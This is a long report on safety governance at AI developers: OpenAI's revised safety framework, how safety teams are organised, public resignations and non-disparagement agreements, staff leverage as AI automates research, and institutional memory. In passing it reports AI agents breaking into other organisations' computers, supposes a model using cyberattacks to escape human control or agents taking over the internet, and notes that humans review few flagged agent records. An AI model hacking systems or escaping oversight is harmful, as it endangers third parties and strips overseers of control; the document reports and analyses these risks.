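There is no comparable public evidence that Madry wanted to keep the persuasion category or that Candela wanted to drop it. The 2023 rules required any team that proposed a change to send the advisory group a written case, with the evidence for and against. If OpenAI followed this procedure, it has a document that would largely settle the question.

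Several other clauses have strong explanations besides the arrival of a new head of Preparedness. OpenAI said that it was releasing models more often and needed automated tests to keep up. It also credited other developers. Its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and its criteria for choosing which dangers to track draw partly on Meta's. The provision about competitors also had a precedent in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, under which Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

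OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to drop persuasion as a risk category. In 2024 it rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion and "low" for every other category, so persuasion was where the model came closest to the level that would have blocked its release.

### Other developers

Google DeepMind revised its safety rules while keeping the same safety leaders. Anca Dragan, who leads its work on AI safety and alignment, and Helen King, who leads on responsibility, signed the announcements of its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and of the revisions in February and September 2025. The September revision added harmful manipulation to the risks the framework covers, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own. Both companies faced competitive pressure, so competition alone cannot explain why OpenAI dropped the subject. But turnover among safety heads is only one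 possible reason for the difference. Others include the companies' products and the results of their own tests.

At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the safety policy. Jared Kaplan took over the post from Sam McCandlish in October 2024. Both were co-founders, so the post did not go to an outsider. In May 2025, under Kaplan, Anthropic narrowed its next security standard so that it no longer covered threats from sophisticated insiders. About a week later, it began applying that standard to a new model. A company can evidently loosen a rule as a deadline approaches, even without a change of leader.

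Meta also broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, moving most of its members to groups building generative AI products. It said this would help it bring responsible practices into those products. OpenAI later made a similar argument for breaking up a team.

OpenAI was strengthening its safeguards in August 2026, within weeks of Heidecke's departure and Scandinaro's move, which also suggests that changes in personnel alone do not explain safety policy. The new monitoring needed about 20% more computing, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the changes to the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. The company's 2025 statement that it expected to update the framework before any model became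 Critical also pushed it towards caution.

### Separate or distributed safety teams

Supporters of spreading safety staff among research and product teams argue that it lets those staff influence a model earlier. By the time a separate team tests a finished model, colleagues have already chosen its training data, its abilities and often its launch date. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), citing Wired, quotes a memo in which Chen said that OpenAI's reorganisation would give safety staff an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. He also said that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate. A single manager for research and safety can settle in a day a dispute that might take two departments weeks. The Next Web adds that a central team can end up receiving warnings that nobody acts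 on.

One argument for a separate safety team is that it reduces conflicts of interest. Researchers may hesitate to report a fault that would delay a model if their manager wants it finished and may control their pay and promotion. A separate team can object with less personal risk. It also makes clear who is responsible if a test does not happen. When three people each cover one subject, they could miss a danger that combines two of those subjects, such as a model that uses cyberattacks to escape human control. METR (2025) published a template for safety frameworks that has separate headings for defining responsibilities and allocating resources.

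The investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 offers some support for making safety teams independent. The investigating board found that NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for their funding, and it recommended a technical authority with its own money and no responsibility for schedules or costs. But AI models are much less well understood than shuttles, and safety staff who never work with the researchers training a model may not know what to look for.

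OpenAI's history suggests that making safety teams separate is not enough. Preparedness was a separate team under Madry in May 2024, when staff reportedly had only nine days to test GPT-4o before its launch. Superalignment was also separate, and its leaders left. Being separate did not give these teams control over launch dates or resources.

The two arguments also concern different things, so a company can combine the arrangements. Testers could work alongside researchers every day while a safety chief outside the research department decides the testers' pay and assignments. Anthropic has part of this combination, since it says it spreads safety work across its main teams and it has a named owner for its policy. But Kaplan was also the chief science officer when he took that job, so the arrangement provides little independence from research.

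The most useful evidence would be a record, under each arrangement, of when staff first raised a safety problem, how long the fix took, and whether the launch date moved. Chen's case is strong if distributed staff find faults earlier and managers act on them. If launches go ahead unchanged despite the earlier findings, independence matters more. It would also help to know how often leadership rejected the advisory group's recommendations, and why. The count alone could mislead, because a group that expects rejection may stop making unwelcome recommendations.

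Counting accidents would be less informative because models became much more capable between 2024 and 2026, so more incidents under a later arrangement would not show that the arrangement was worse. Astra's designation as Critical is weak evidence for the same reason. It shows that staff could still raise an alarm after the July reorganisation, but they did so just after a public attack had made the danger hard to ignore.

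OpenAI probably holds much of the better evidence in its own records. The outside assessors it admitted in November 2026 may also get closer to that evidence, although OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists their subjects as alignment, safeguards and monitoring. To judge the organisation as well as the models, they would need access to past launch decisions and permission to publish their findings.

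## Resigning, staying and speaking out

Staff who lose an argument about safety, or lose their team, can stay and keep arguing, leave quietly, or leave and explain why in public. Each choice also affects the colleagues who remain.

### When the threat of leaving helps

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman argued that a complaint carries more weight if the listener believes the complainer might leave. The threat has to be credible and the departure has to harm the organisation, so a junior analyst on a work visa may have little leverage. It also helps if the complainer would stay once the organisation gave way. Hirschman pointed to the boycott, in which customers leave but promise to return if the firm changes its policy. OpenAI staff made a similar conditional threat in 2023, when they threatened to join Microsoft unless the board met their demands.

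Easy exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman's example is a declining state school with good private schools nearby. The parents who care most about teaching notice the decline first and move their children, so the school loses the people most likely to fight for improvement. He had seen something similar on Nigeria's railways, which stayed inefficient even though they were losing customers to lorries. The government covered the losses, and the customers who would have complained loudest had already left.

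An AI developer with eager investors is in a similar position when safety researchers leave. Their departure may not delay any product, and the most worried researchers can usually find work at a more cautious company or a nonprofit. Daniel Kokotajlo's description of colleagues at OpenAI giving up one by one fits this pattern.

Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that makes people reluctant to leave even when they are unhappy. It usually encourages voice, since people who intend to stay have a reason to fix things. But loyalty can also delay voice. People who went through long training or a hard selection process to join want to believe they chose well, and may not admit even to themselves that the organisation is getting worse. Hirschman expected them to protest more fiercely than others once they did admit it.

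People can also remain exposed to some harms after they leave. A researcher who quits an AI company is still affected by its models, whereas a parent who moves a child to another school escapes the bad teaching. Hirschman thought this would keep many people in their jobs, because they would fear that policy might get worse without them. By this reasoning, the case for staying grows stronger as the policy becomes more dangerous.

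### The effectiveness trap

In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, a 1968 essay in The Atlantic, James Thomson asked why so few officials who doubted the war had opposed it openly. Thomson was an East Asia specialist who had worked at the State Department and the White House until 1966. He blamed what he called the effectiveness trap. Officials thought they would lose their reputation for being effective if they fought the president's policy, so they gave way on each decision to keep their influence for the next.

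Thomson also saw officials turn dissent into a routine. George Ball, the undersecretary of state, argued against escalating the war, and his colleagues came to treat him as the house critic. This let Ball feel that he had done his duty and his colleagues feel that they had heard both sides. Hirschman added that dissenters lose power when colleagues can predict their objections and so discount them in advance.

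A head of safety at an AI developer could fail by objecting to every launch or by never objecting. Deciding beforehand what would justify a formal objection or a resignation, and telling a trusted colleague, would make it harder to keep putting off acting. However, Thomson's essay is one insider's account and does not show how often the silent officials would have changed anything by speaking.

In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), the political scientist Edward Weisband and the lawyer Thomas Franck examined 389 resignations from high office in the United States between 1900 and 1970. Only 34 of these officials, or 8.7%, protested publicly as they left. British ministers who resigned protested publicly much more often. They normally kept their seats in Parliament, which gave them an audience and a route back to office, whereas American officials usually returned to law firms or companies that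 valued discretion.

Nobody has made a similar count for AI developers, and the press mostly covers people who protest publicly when they leave. AI researchers who protest have more places to work afterward than Weisband and Franck's officials did, so the share who do so publicly may be higher. But a quiet or friendly exit can conceal a serious dispute. Ilya Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo against Sam Altman in 2023, yet in his farewell message the following May, which Goldman and Kahn quoted, he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial".

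### What speaking out costs

AI researchers receive much of their pay in shares that vest, or become theirs, in stages. Those who leave early lose any shares that haven't vested. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said he had worked there for four months and needed to stay for six before any of his shares vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic was then preparing a stock market listing that could value it at nearly $2 trillion. Coxon argued that he no longer stood to gain from raising the company's value, though he still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

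Confidentiality agreements also make it hard for researchers to back up their criticism. A researcher can safely call a company's culture careless, but the test result or internal message that would prove it is often secret. Many public resignations are therefore vague, and critics dismiss them for lacking evidence. Coxon rejects the word "whistleblower". He told the Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by the Hindustan Times as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, that he had revealed no company secrets and had only said publicly what researchers discuss in private.

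A non-disparagement agreement forbids even criticism that is true and reveals nothing secret. As The Obsolete Newsletter describes, people leaving OpenAI used to have to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused to sign when he resigned in April 2024. He wrote online that the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

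The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox on 17 May 2024, and reported that the agreement barred people from mentioning that it existed. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. He said the clause allowing this should never have been in the documents and that he had not known about it. Piper then published company papers, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel shares. Within a week of her first article, OpenAI promised not to cancel any vested shares and released former staff from their non-disparagement terms, except where the company had also agreed not to disparage them.

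Few departures have such a well-documented effect on policy. Kokotajlo's refusal and the article came before the change, and Altman responded to the article directly. Refusing also left Kokotajlo free to describe what he had turned down. OpenAI had other reasons to give way. Its current staff were angry, and US regulators can penalise agreements that discourage people from reporting wrongdoing. But it had known about the legal risks before May and kept the terms until they became public. The change was also easy to make, since it delayed no model and took no computing power from another team.

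On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI staff, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, four of whom were still at OpenAI. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

1. not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested pay;
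2. to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
3. to support open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets;
4. not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had already met most of the first demand. A month later Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms, and said it would not enforce them against people with safety concerns. The fourth demand was much harder for an employer to accept, because it would let staff decide when a danger justified publishing a secret. California later gave some of these staff legal protection.

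### Five public departures

People who left AI companies between 2024 and 2026 made quite different complaints. Jan Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI, said he had disagreed with its leaders about priorities "for quite some time", so he had evidently raised his objections before resigning. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, cited several interconnected crises in a two-page letter, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026), but Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he did not specify why he was leaving. Zoë Hitzig, an economist, wrote in the New York Times that she had left OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT.

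Coxon specialised in pretraining, not safety. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text and images. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned around the end of September 2026, going by Geo News (2026). He published an essay in The Atlantic, and Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes much of it.

| Person | What they said | What they asked for | What followed | Who else was pressing for it |
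|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | Staff should treat the work more seriously and change the company's culture | OpenAI broke up his team, then created a Safety and Security Committee 11 days after his statement | Other departing safety staff |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | "The world is in peril", and it is hard to "let our values govern our actions" | Nothing specific from Anthropic | No known move towards caution | No specific demand for others to share |
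| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | Advertising could give OpenAI reasons to manipulate people who confide in ChatGPT | Other ways to pay for free access, or independent oversight of users' data | OpenAI went ahead with advertising | Anthropic, which promised to keep advertisements out of its own chatbot |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Developers are "gambling with our lives" | Agreements to slow down, perhaps including a temporary ban on improving models | Several chief executives backed a slower pace within days, but no ban | Signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", OpenAI's chief scientist, Senator Bernie Sanders |
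| David Robinson, OpenAI, about October 2026 | OpenAI is "failing to achieve the level of care" needed | More safety expertise from other fields, and new science before much more capable models | OpenAI cited its work with outside evaluators and closer monitoring, both already under way | The three researchers OpenAI had just dismissed, on outside checks and monitoring |

A policy change that follows a resignation may be unrelated to it, as the events after Sharma's letter illustrate. Later that February, Anthropic abandoned a unilateral commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* lists this change among the gaps between the company's warnings and its conduct. If Anthropic had tightened its policy instead, many people would have credited Sharma.

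Leike is more likely to have had some effect, because OpenAI created its committee so soon afterwards, but the company was also under pressure over its exit agreements. Hitzig made the most specific request of the five, but granting it would have cost OpenAI a source of revenue.

Robinson acknowledged that announcing a resignation from OpenAI had become "something of a cliché". Robinson asked in part for knowledge that does not yet exist, so it is hard to say what would count as success.

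### Did Coxon bring on the calls to slow down?

Coxon announced his resignation in seven posts on 8 September 2026. Four days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in an essay. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon backed Amodei, according to *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (Das, 2026). The Journal's profile credits Coxon with setting off a reaction to worrying developments that had been accumulating.

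The order of events supports only part of this claim. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that two days before Coxon resigned, Pachocki wrote that he favoured both voluntary steps to slow development and binding rules. Both companies had also paused some of their work after their models broke into other organisations' computers that summer. The new developments after 8 September were a chief executive's detailed plan and his rivals' public support for it.

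In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that two things had convinced him "over the last few months". One was how fast AI had advanced since about the start of summer, partly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). He estimated that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

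The essay does not name Coxon, which proves little because Amodei might have avoided naming an employee who had just embarrassed the company. But a resignation four days earlier cannot have started a decision that took months, and Anthropic probably needed more than four days to agree to place outside evaluators in its offices.

Coxon gave much of the credit to the security incidents. In a post translated in Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, he wrote that warnings such as the Hugging Face attack had made agreements among US developers more feasible. He told Axios that the incidents had made the danger clear. The same events therefore seem to have influenced both his resignation and Amodei's essay.

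The earlier resignations of Leike and Sharma offer a rough comparison with Coxon's case. Neither led rival chief executives to call for a slowdown, and neither followed an attack like the one on Hugging Face. But they also got far less publicity. Leike's statement reached about 6 million views and Sharma's about 1 million, while Coxon's first post had 169 million by 13 September, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

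The publicity probably affected when the chief executives spoke and how people received their message. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the commentator Alberto, argues that Coxon helped prepare an audience for Amodei. The day after the essay appeared, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Without Coxon, the essay might have come later or drawn less support, but Amodei would probably still have written something like it. Dated drafts or messages among the chief executives could show whether that is right.

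People who stayed at Anthropic also made Coxon's warning more credible. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent systems safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote that senior employees tended to be more worried than junior ones. Some reports counted Joe Benton as a third Anthropic employee who agreed, but he had left for METR in late August. Coxon's departure prompted others to speak out, whereas Hirschman mostly treated exit as a loss of voice.

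In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon claimed that executives who sounded sensible in the press expressed fear in private. Zvi Mowshowitz called the replies a preference cascade, in which people reveal an existing belief once they see others do so. Lichtenberg suggests an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a claim that seems more plausible the more often people hear it. The first explanation fits the researchers better, because their concern was not new. In a 2022 survey, machine learning researchers typically put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5%. The second explanation may fit much of the public, who had no inside knowledge to check the claim against.

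Even if Coxon sped up the chief executives' calls, he did not get what he asked for. He thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In a later essay, Amodei promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared this to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

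### The case for staying

The argument for staying at a developer despite serious objections usually depends on four premises:

1. The company will build powerful models with or without this employee.
2. It will make safer decisions with the employee than with a replacement.
3. The employee can do more good there than elsewhere.
4. The employee's own work does not add much to the danger.

The first premise is true of almost any individual but not of a large group, as OpenAI's board discovered in 2023. Coxon challenged it when he asked researchers whether they should put their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'". He said Anthropic used similar reasoning and was racing because it believed nobody else would act responsibly. If every employee and company expects to be replaced by someone worse, they may all continue with work that most of them would prefer to stop together.

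The second and third premises are easier to test when the employee has a definite task. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, belonged to the team that OpenAI broke up in May 2024. He wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that he would spend his remaining months there doing his best for safety. For example, he hoped to move watermarking, which hides a signal in AI-written text so that software can recognise it, towards release. That August the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a working tool but had not released it. His work may still prove useful, but staying did not get the measure adopted that year.

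These two premises can also lead people into Thomson's trap, since an employee can always claim that their influence will matter at the next decision. Employees can check this claim by listing the decisions they have changed in the past year. Some good safety work would not appear on the list, such as finding a fault that colleagues fixed without argument, but an empty list after several years should count against staying.

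Whether the fourth premise holds depends heavily on the job. Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities contributes less to the race than someone who makes models more capable. According to the Journal's profile, a friend had tried to persuade Coxon to leave pretraining because the work could be dangerous for the world. He stayed at the time. He said he had assumed that governments would coordinate a slowdown if one became necessary.

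### The case for leaving

The argument for leaving also has four premises:

1. The company's present course is dangerous.
2. Arguing from inside has not changed it and probably will not.
3. Leaving would do some good, by withholding labour, allowing the person to speak freely or letting them do more useful work.
4. That good would outweigh the loss of a cautious voice inside.

Hubinger and Coxon both accept something close to the first premise, but Hubinger stayed and Coxon left. Hubinger believes Anthropic "is trying its best". Coxon said he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners. People who agree about the danger can still make different decisions about staying because they disagree about whether the company will respond to it.

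Each departure can make the second premise more convincing to those who remain, and so can make the next departure more reasonable, even if the company's policy has not changed. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in late 2024, was troubled by how its culture had changed after important colleagues left, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*. She thought she could do more for safety from outside.

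As for the third premise, losing one researcher will hardly slow a company with thousands of staff. Public criticism can do more, but its effect is hard to predict, as the very different audiences for Sharma and Coxon show. Moving to an outside evaluator, as Benton did, may combine some advantages of resigning and staying, but the evaluator has access only as long as the developer allows it.

The fourth premise is weakest for people with authority or rare access, such as members of a committee that can block a release. It is stronger for people whose managers have stopped listening to them, or whose work mostly makes models more powerful.

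### Whether staff are losing their leverage

If AI systems take over more of the research, a company may need fewer people, and a threat of mass resignation would put less pressure on it. Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek, told Das that improving technology used to require human capital but that "now one needs only infrastructure capital".

His claim is too strong for 2026, but *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects figures that suggest a trend in that direction. Anthropic reported in November that its Claude models wrote more than 90% of the code added to its main codebase. By Anthropic's own rating, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still set the main research directions and approve major training runs and releases.

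As AI automates more of a project, the remaining human work can become more important for a while. Suppose a project takes 100 days of human work, and AI agents become able to do 90 days of it almost instantly. The project now takes about 10 days, nearly all of which depend on the people doing the rest, and it stops if they walk out. Anthropic has said that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, which suggests that people are still a serious bottleneck.

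Employees' leverage would therefore shift to fewer people before it disappeared. Engineers whose tasks the agents had taken over would lose most of theirs, while the few people who set directions and approve decisions would gain some. Those people are mostly senior, and many have large shareholdings and close ties to the chief executive, so they may be less willing to use it. Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to push companies to hand these decisions to agents as well, and cite developers who expect that they could complete the process in 2027 or 2028.

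Staff may also lose some of the knowledge they need to speak out usefully. Anthropic's monitoring systems flag roughly 100,000 records of AI agents' activity each week, and people review about 50 of them. An employee who never sees what the agents are doing cannot warn anyone about it, inside the company or outside. Staff who are keeping mass resignation as a last resort therefore have a reason to bargain earlier, while the company still needs them to do the work and they still understand enough of it to know what to ask for.

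## How organisations forget past decisions

When a safety researcher leaves an AI developer, the company loses some of its institutional memory, meaning its usable knowledge of past decisions, the reasons for them, and past mistakes. A new manager may find a rule that delays every release by a week, meet nobody who can explain it, and drop it. A safety measure can lapse this way without anyone having argued against it.

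### Where organisations keep their memory

Christopher Pollitt, a scholar of public management, found organisational memory in the heads of staff, in databases and paper records, in management systems, and in an organisation's norms and values. The political scientist Alastair Stark adds people outside the organisation, who may remember what its own staff do not. Each store can fail in its own way:

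| Store | What it holds | How an organisation loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Decisions, test results, minutes | Staff don't write things down, lose the records, can't open them or never look |
| Routines | What to do and when | A reorganisation breaks them up, or they continue after everyone has forgotten the reason |
| People | Reasons, judgement, contacts | They resign, retire, move post or lose their jobs |
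| Shared stories | Why things changed after a crisis | The people who told them leave, or retelling distorts them |
| Outsiders | Past promises and failures | The organisation stops talking to them |

Routines depend least on particular people. Levitt and March (1988) write that they can survive "considerable turnover in individual actors". A developer can keep testing whether each model can help with biological weapons long after the people who designed the test have left. But if nobody remembers why they chose the passing score, the next team under pressure to release a model has little reason to defend that score.

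The simplest way for an organisation to forget a decision is never to write it down. According to Tech Brew, the investigation of Sam Altman's dismissal never produced a written report. Altman told the New Yorker he believed that every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing. A person with direct knowledge called this a lie, in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Either way, a future director who wants more than the published summary will have to ask people who were there.

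Good files may not be enough to preserve an organisation's memory. In *Singular Memory or Institutional Memories*, Corbett, Grube and colleagues draw on 40 interviews about four policies in three countries to argue that documents matter when people keep discussing them. In Victoria, Australia, for example, an auditor's report on the introduction of smart electricity meters became part of officials' account of the policy as a failure. The researchers doubt that better filing and slower staff movement would restore government memory, because much of the knowledge is now spread across agencies, companies and community groups.

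### Why government agencies forget

Pollitt (2000), in *Institutional Amnesia*, argued that public bodies were becoming less able and less willing to use their past experience. He blamed frequent restructuring, the move from paper to constantly changing software, the decline of the lifelong public service career, and management fashions that treated the past as irrelevant. Britain's National Health Service went through major restructurings in 1982, 1984, 1989–91, 1995 and 1997–98. One new hospital chief executive proudly told Pollitt that she had removed all but one of the service directors within 18 months.

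His examples show how staff movement makes even well-kept records useless. He asked a senior official at the European Commission why planners made so little use of evaluations of earlier programmes. She said the archives existed, but staff had no time to consult them, and senior people moved so often that some didn't know about them. Ambitious officials changed posts about every three years, and a reputation for deep expertise could hold them back. At OFTEL, Britain's telecommunications regulator, turnover was so high and record keeping so poor that outside consultants were sometimes the best substitute for institutional memory.

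Forgetting can also wear down the people who want to keep a policy. A manager at a British agency complained of having to make the same case for funding every year because staff at its parent department kept changing, as is common in the civil service. A safety team in that position would spend part of each year arguing again for a budget it had already won.

Pollitt had a collection of cases and wrote that nobody had done the research needed to estimate how widespread the problem was. He also noted that an organisation can forget why it adopted a procedure and still be unable to stop following it.

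Stark gathered more systematic evidence by asking what governments remembered of the lessons of four disasters. According to ANZSOG's *Why government agencies forget* (2019), a summary from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, he studied these inquiries:

- the Pitt Review of the 2007 floods in England;
- the Canterbury Earthquakes Royal Commission in New Zealand, after the earthquake of February 2011 killed 185 people;
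- the Victorian Bushfires Royal Commission in Australia, after the Black Saturday fires of 2009 killed 173;
- the commission on the outbreak of SARS, a respiratory disease, that killed 44 people in Ontario, Canada.

*Explaining institutional amnesia in government* (Stark, 2019) gives four explanations of why governments forget, based mainly on 100 interviews with ministers, officials and other public-sector leaders.

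The interviewees most often mentioned churn, meaning staff movement and restructuring. It was worst in central agencies, where officials on a fast track to promotion soon moved on. Departments responsible for one policy area forgot somewhat more slowly, partly because interest groups kept reminding them. Expert agencies remembered best because their specialists stayed to develop their knowledge and saw preserving lessons as part of their job.

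His next explanation is weak absorptive capacity, which means that an organisation cannot build a lesson into its existing systems. Reforms on floods, bushfires and earthquakes all had to fit into complicated planning law, and some were lost in the process. Independent oversight helped in Victoria, where an official monitor checked whether the government was carrying out the bushfires commission's recommendations.

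Some forgetting was deliberate. Interviewees described ministers who moved on as elections and media attention required, and people who encouraged others to forget after a crisis because it suited the policy they wanted. Memory also depended on storytellers, people who could explain what had happened in the crisis and why the rules had changed. An agency that lost them could still have the rule but no longer know the reason for it.

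The interviews are better evidence of how forgetting happens than of how much each cause contributes. Officials notice staff turnover more easily than the quiet suppression of a lesson, so counting how often they mention each cause probably overstates the role of turnover. The interviews may also miss decisions that nobody remembers, since the people best able to describe what an agency has forgotten are those who still remember it.

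### When forgetting helps

Forgetting past decisions is sometimes useful. Stark (2024), in *Institutional Amnesia in Government*, points out that a newcomer who doesn't know how things have always been done may find a better way, and that officials who change posts carry knowledge between agencies. Forgetting for a time can also help people recover from a shared trauma or failure, but it can equally let them avoid a wrong they ought to face. He cites research on companies suggesting that new methods are only partly adopted if the old ones stay in use, so managers may have to remove the old ones deliberately.

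Researchers have long suspected that the best amount of turnover is above zero. In 1984 Michael Abelson and Barry Baysinger proposed that performance rises with turnover at first, as fresh ideas arrive and weak performers leave, and falls once the losses outweigh these gains. Stark thinks that the right amount depends on the organisation and that nobody can put a number on it.

In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), the organisation theorist James March built a simulation that shows why some turnover might help. The simulation represents reality as 30 questions, each with one right answer. An organisation's 50 members start with random beliefs about the answers or none at all. Its code, the set of beliefs contained in its rules and procedures, starts empty.

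Members and code then learn from each other, period by period. If a member disagrees with the code on a question, the member adopts the code's answer with a fixed probability, which measures how fast the organisation socialises its people. The code learns only from members who have more right answers overall than it does. If most of these better-informed members disagree with the code on a question, the probability that it adopts their view is:

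1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Here *p* measures how readily the code learns, and *k* is the number of better-informed members who disagree with the code minus the number who agree. The formula works as if each of the *k* extra dissenters had a separate chance *p* of changing the code, so the code stays the same only if all of them fail.

Suppose *p* is 0.5 and the better-informed group has four dissenters and one supporter of the existing rule. Then *k* is 3, and the chance of a change in that period is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If two dissenters resign, *k* falls to 1 and the chance falls to 50%, so change is slower but still possible. If a third resigns, the remaining dissenter and supporter cancel each other out and the rule stays as it is. A small group of informed critics can therefore lose its influence quite suddenly.

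In March's simulations, members left at random and recruits with random beliefs replaced them. The average member knew less as turnover rose, because long-serving members had learned more. Turnover also made the code worse when members adopted its beliefs slowly. When they adopted them quickly, a moderate amount of turnover improved the code, because existing members soon agreed with it and only newcomers, who knew less than the people they replaced but held different beliefs, could still correct it.

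Turnover mattered most when reality changed. March ran a version in which each right answer had a 2% chance of flipping each period. Without turnover, the code improved for a while and then declined until it was no better than chance, because everybody agreed and nobody noticed the answers had changed. When each member had a 10% chance of being replaced each period, the code stayed moderately accurate.

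High turnover may help AI developers less than this result suggests, even though AI changes fast. March noted that recruits who resemble the code bring much less benefit, and Benjamin Schneider's account of hiring predicts that organisations will choose such recruits. Departures from AI developers may not be random either. If the better-informed critics leave most often, turnover removes the people the code could have learned from.

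A more basic limit of the model is that March wrote the right answers himself, so his program could pick out the better-informed members. In a dispute over AI safety, each side thinks it is better informed, and the event that would settle it might be the catastrophe one side wants to prevent. Some disputes are also about values, such as how much delay a small reduction in risk is worth, and have no right answer of the kind the model needs. The simulation shows how new people can improve an organisation's knowledge, but not whether a particular change of staff at OpenAI did so.

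### Ethics staff and reorganisations

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) studied what happens to this kind of knowledge inside technology companies. They interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff. To find out how colleagues saw the ethics teams, they included four people who worked in machine learning but did not specialise in ethics. They also spent about 40 hours in 2022 observing talks, conferences and online seminars on AI ethics.

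The ethics staff usually had no power to change a product before launch, so they depended on persuasion and needed to know whom to persuade. One interviewee, whom the researchers call Dave, would find out who had the most influence on a product team before deciding whom to invite to hear his results. Another, Ayesha, said she had to carefully ration her requests to engineers to stay on good terms with them.

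Reorganisations threatened both knowledge and relationships. Several interviewees said their companies often rearranged teams, in keeping with a style of software development that values speed and frequent changes of direction. James, a doctoral student, had three bosses during a three-month internship. He had no access to earlier knowledge that might have helped him do the job better and avoid repeating projects others had tried. He thought managers experimented with the company's structure the way they did with a website, making small changes to see whether the numbers improved.

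Frequent reorganisation may weaken ethics work more than other work, even if the managers who order the changes have no view on ethics. A product manager who moves to a new team still has formal authority over launches and budgets, but an ethics specialist who relies on goodwill has to build it up again with new colleagues.

The evidence for this is thin, though. The only detailed example is James, an intern, who would know little of a company's history under any manager. Ali and colleagues say only that reorganisations could damage working relationships, and they did not compare reorganised teams with others. They approached more than 150 people, but many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, and those who agreed may have had unusually good or bad experiences.

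The study also reflects conditions in 2022, before or within weeks of ChatGPT's release, at companies with about 6,000 to hundreds of thousands of employees. Safety staff at today's AI developers often work on more central problems and may have better access to executives. But they still go through reorganisations, as OpenAI's safety teams have. Interviews with people who joined these teams just before and just after a reorganisation would show how much of the earlier work had reached them.

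### OpenAI's promise of computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in *Introducing Superalignment*. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of controlling AI much more capable than people. Compute, or computing power, largely determines which experiments an AI team can run. The New Yorker later estimated that the promised share might be worth more than a billion dollars.

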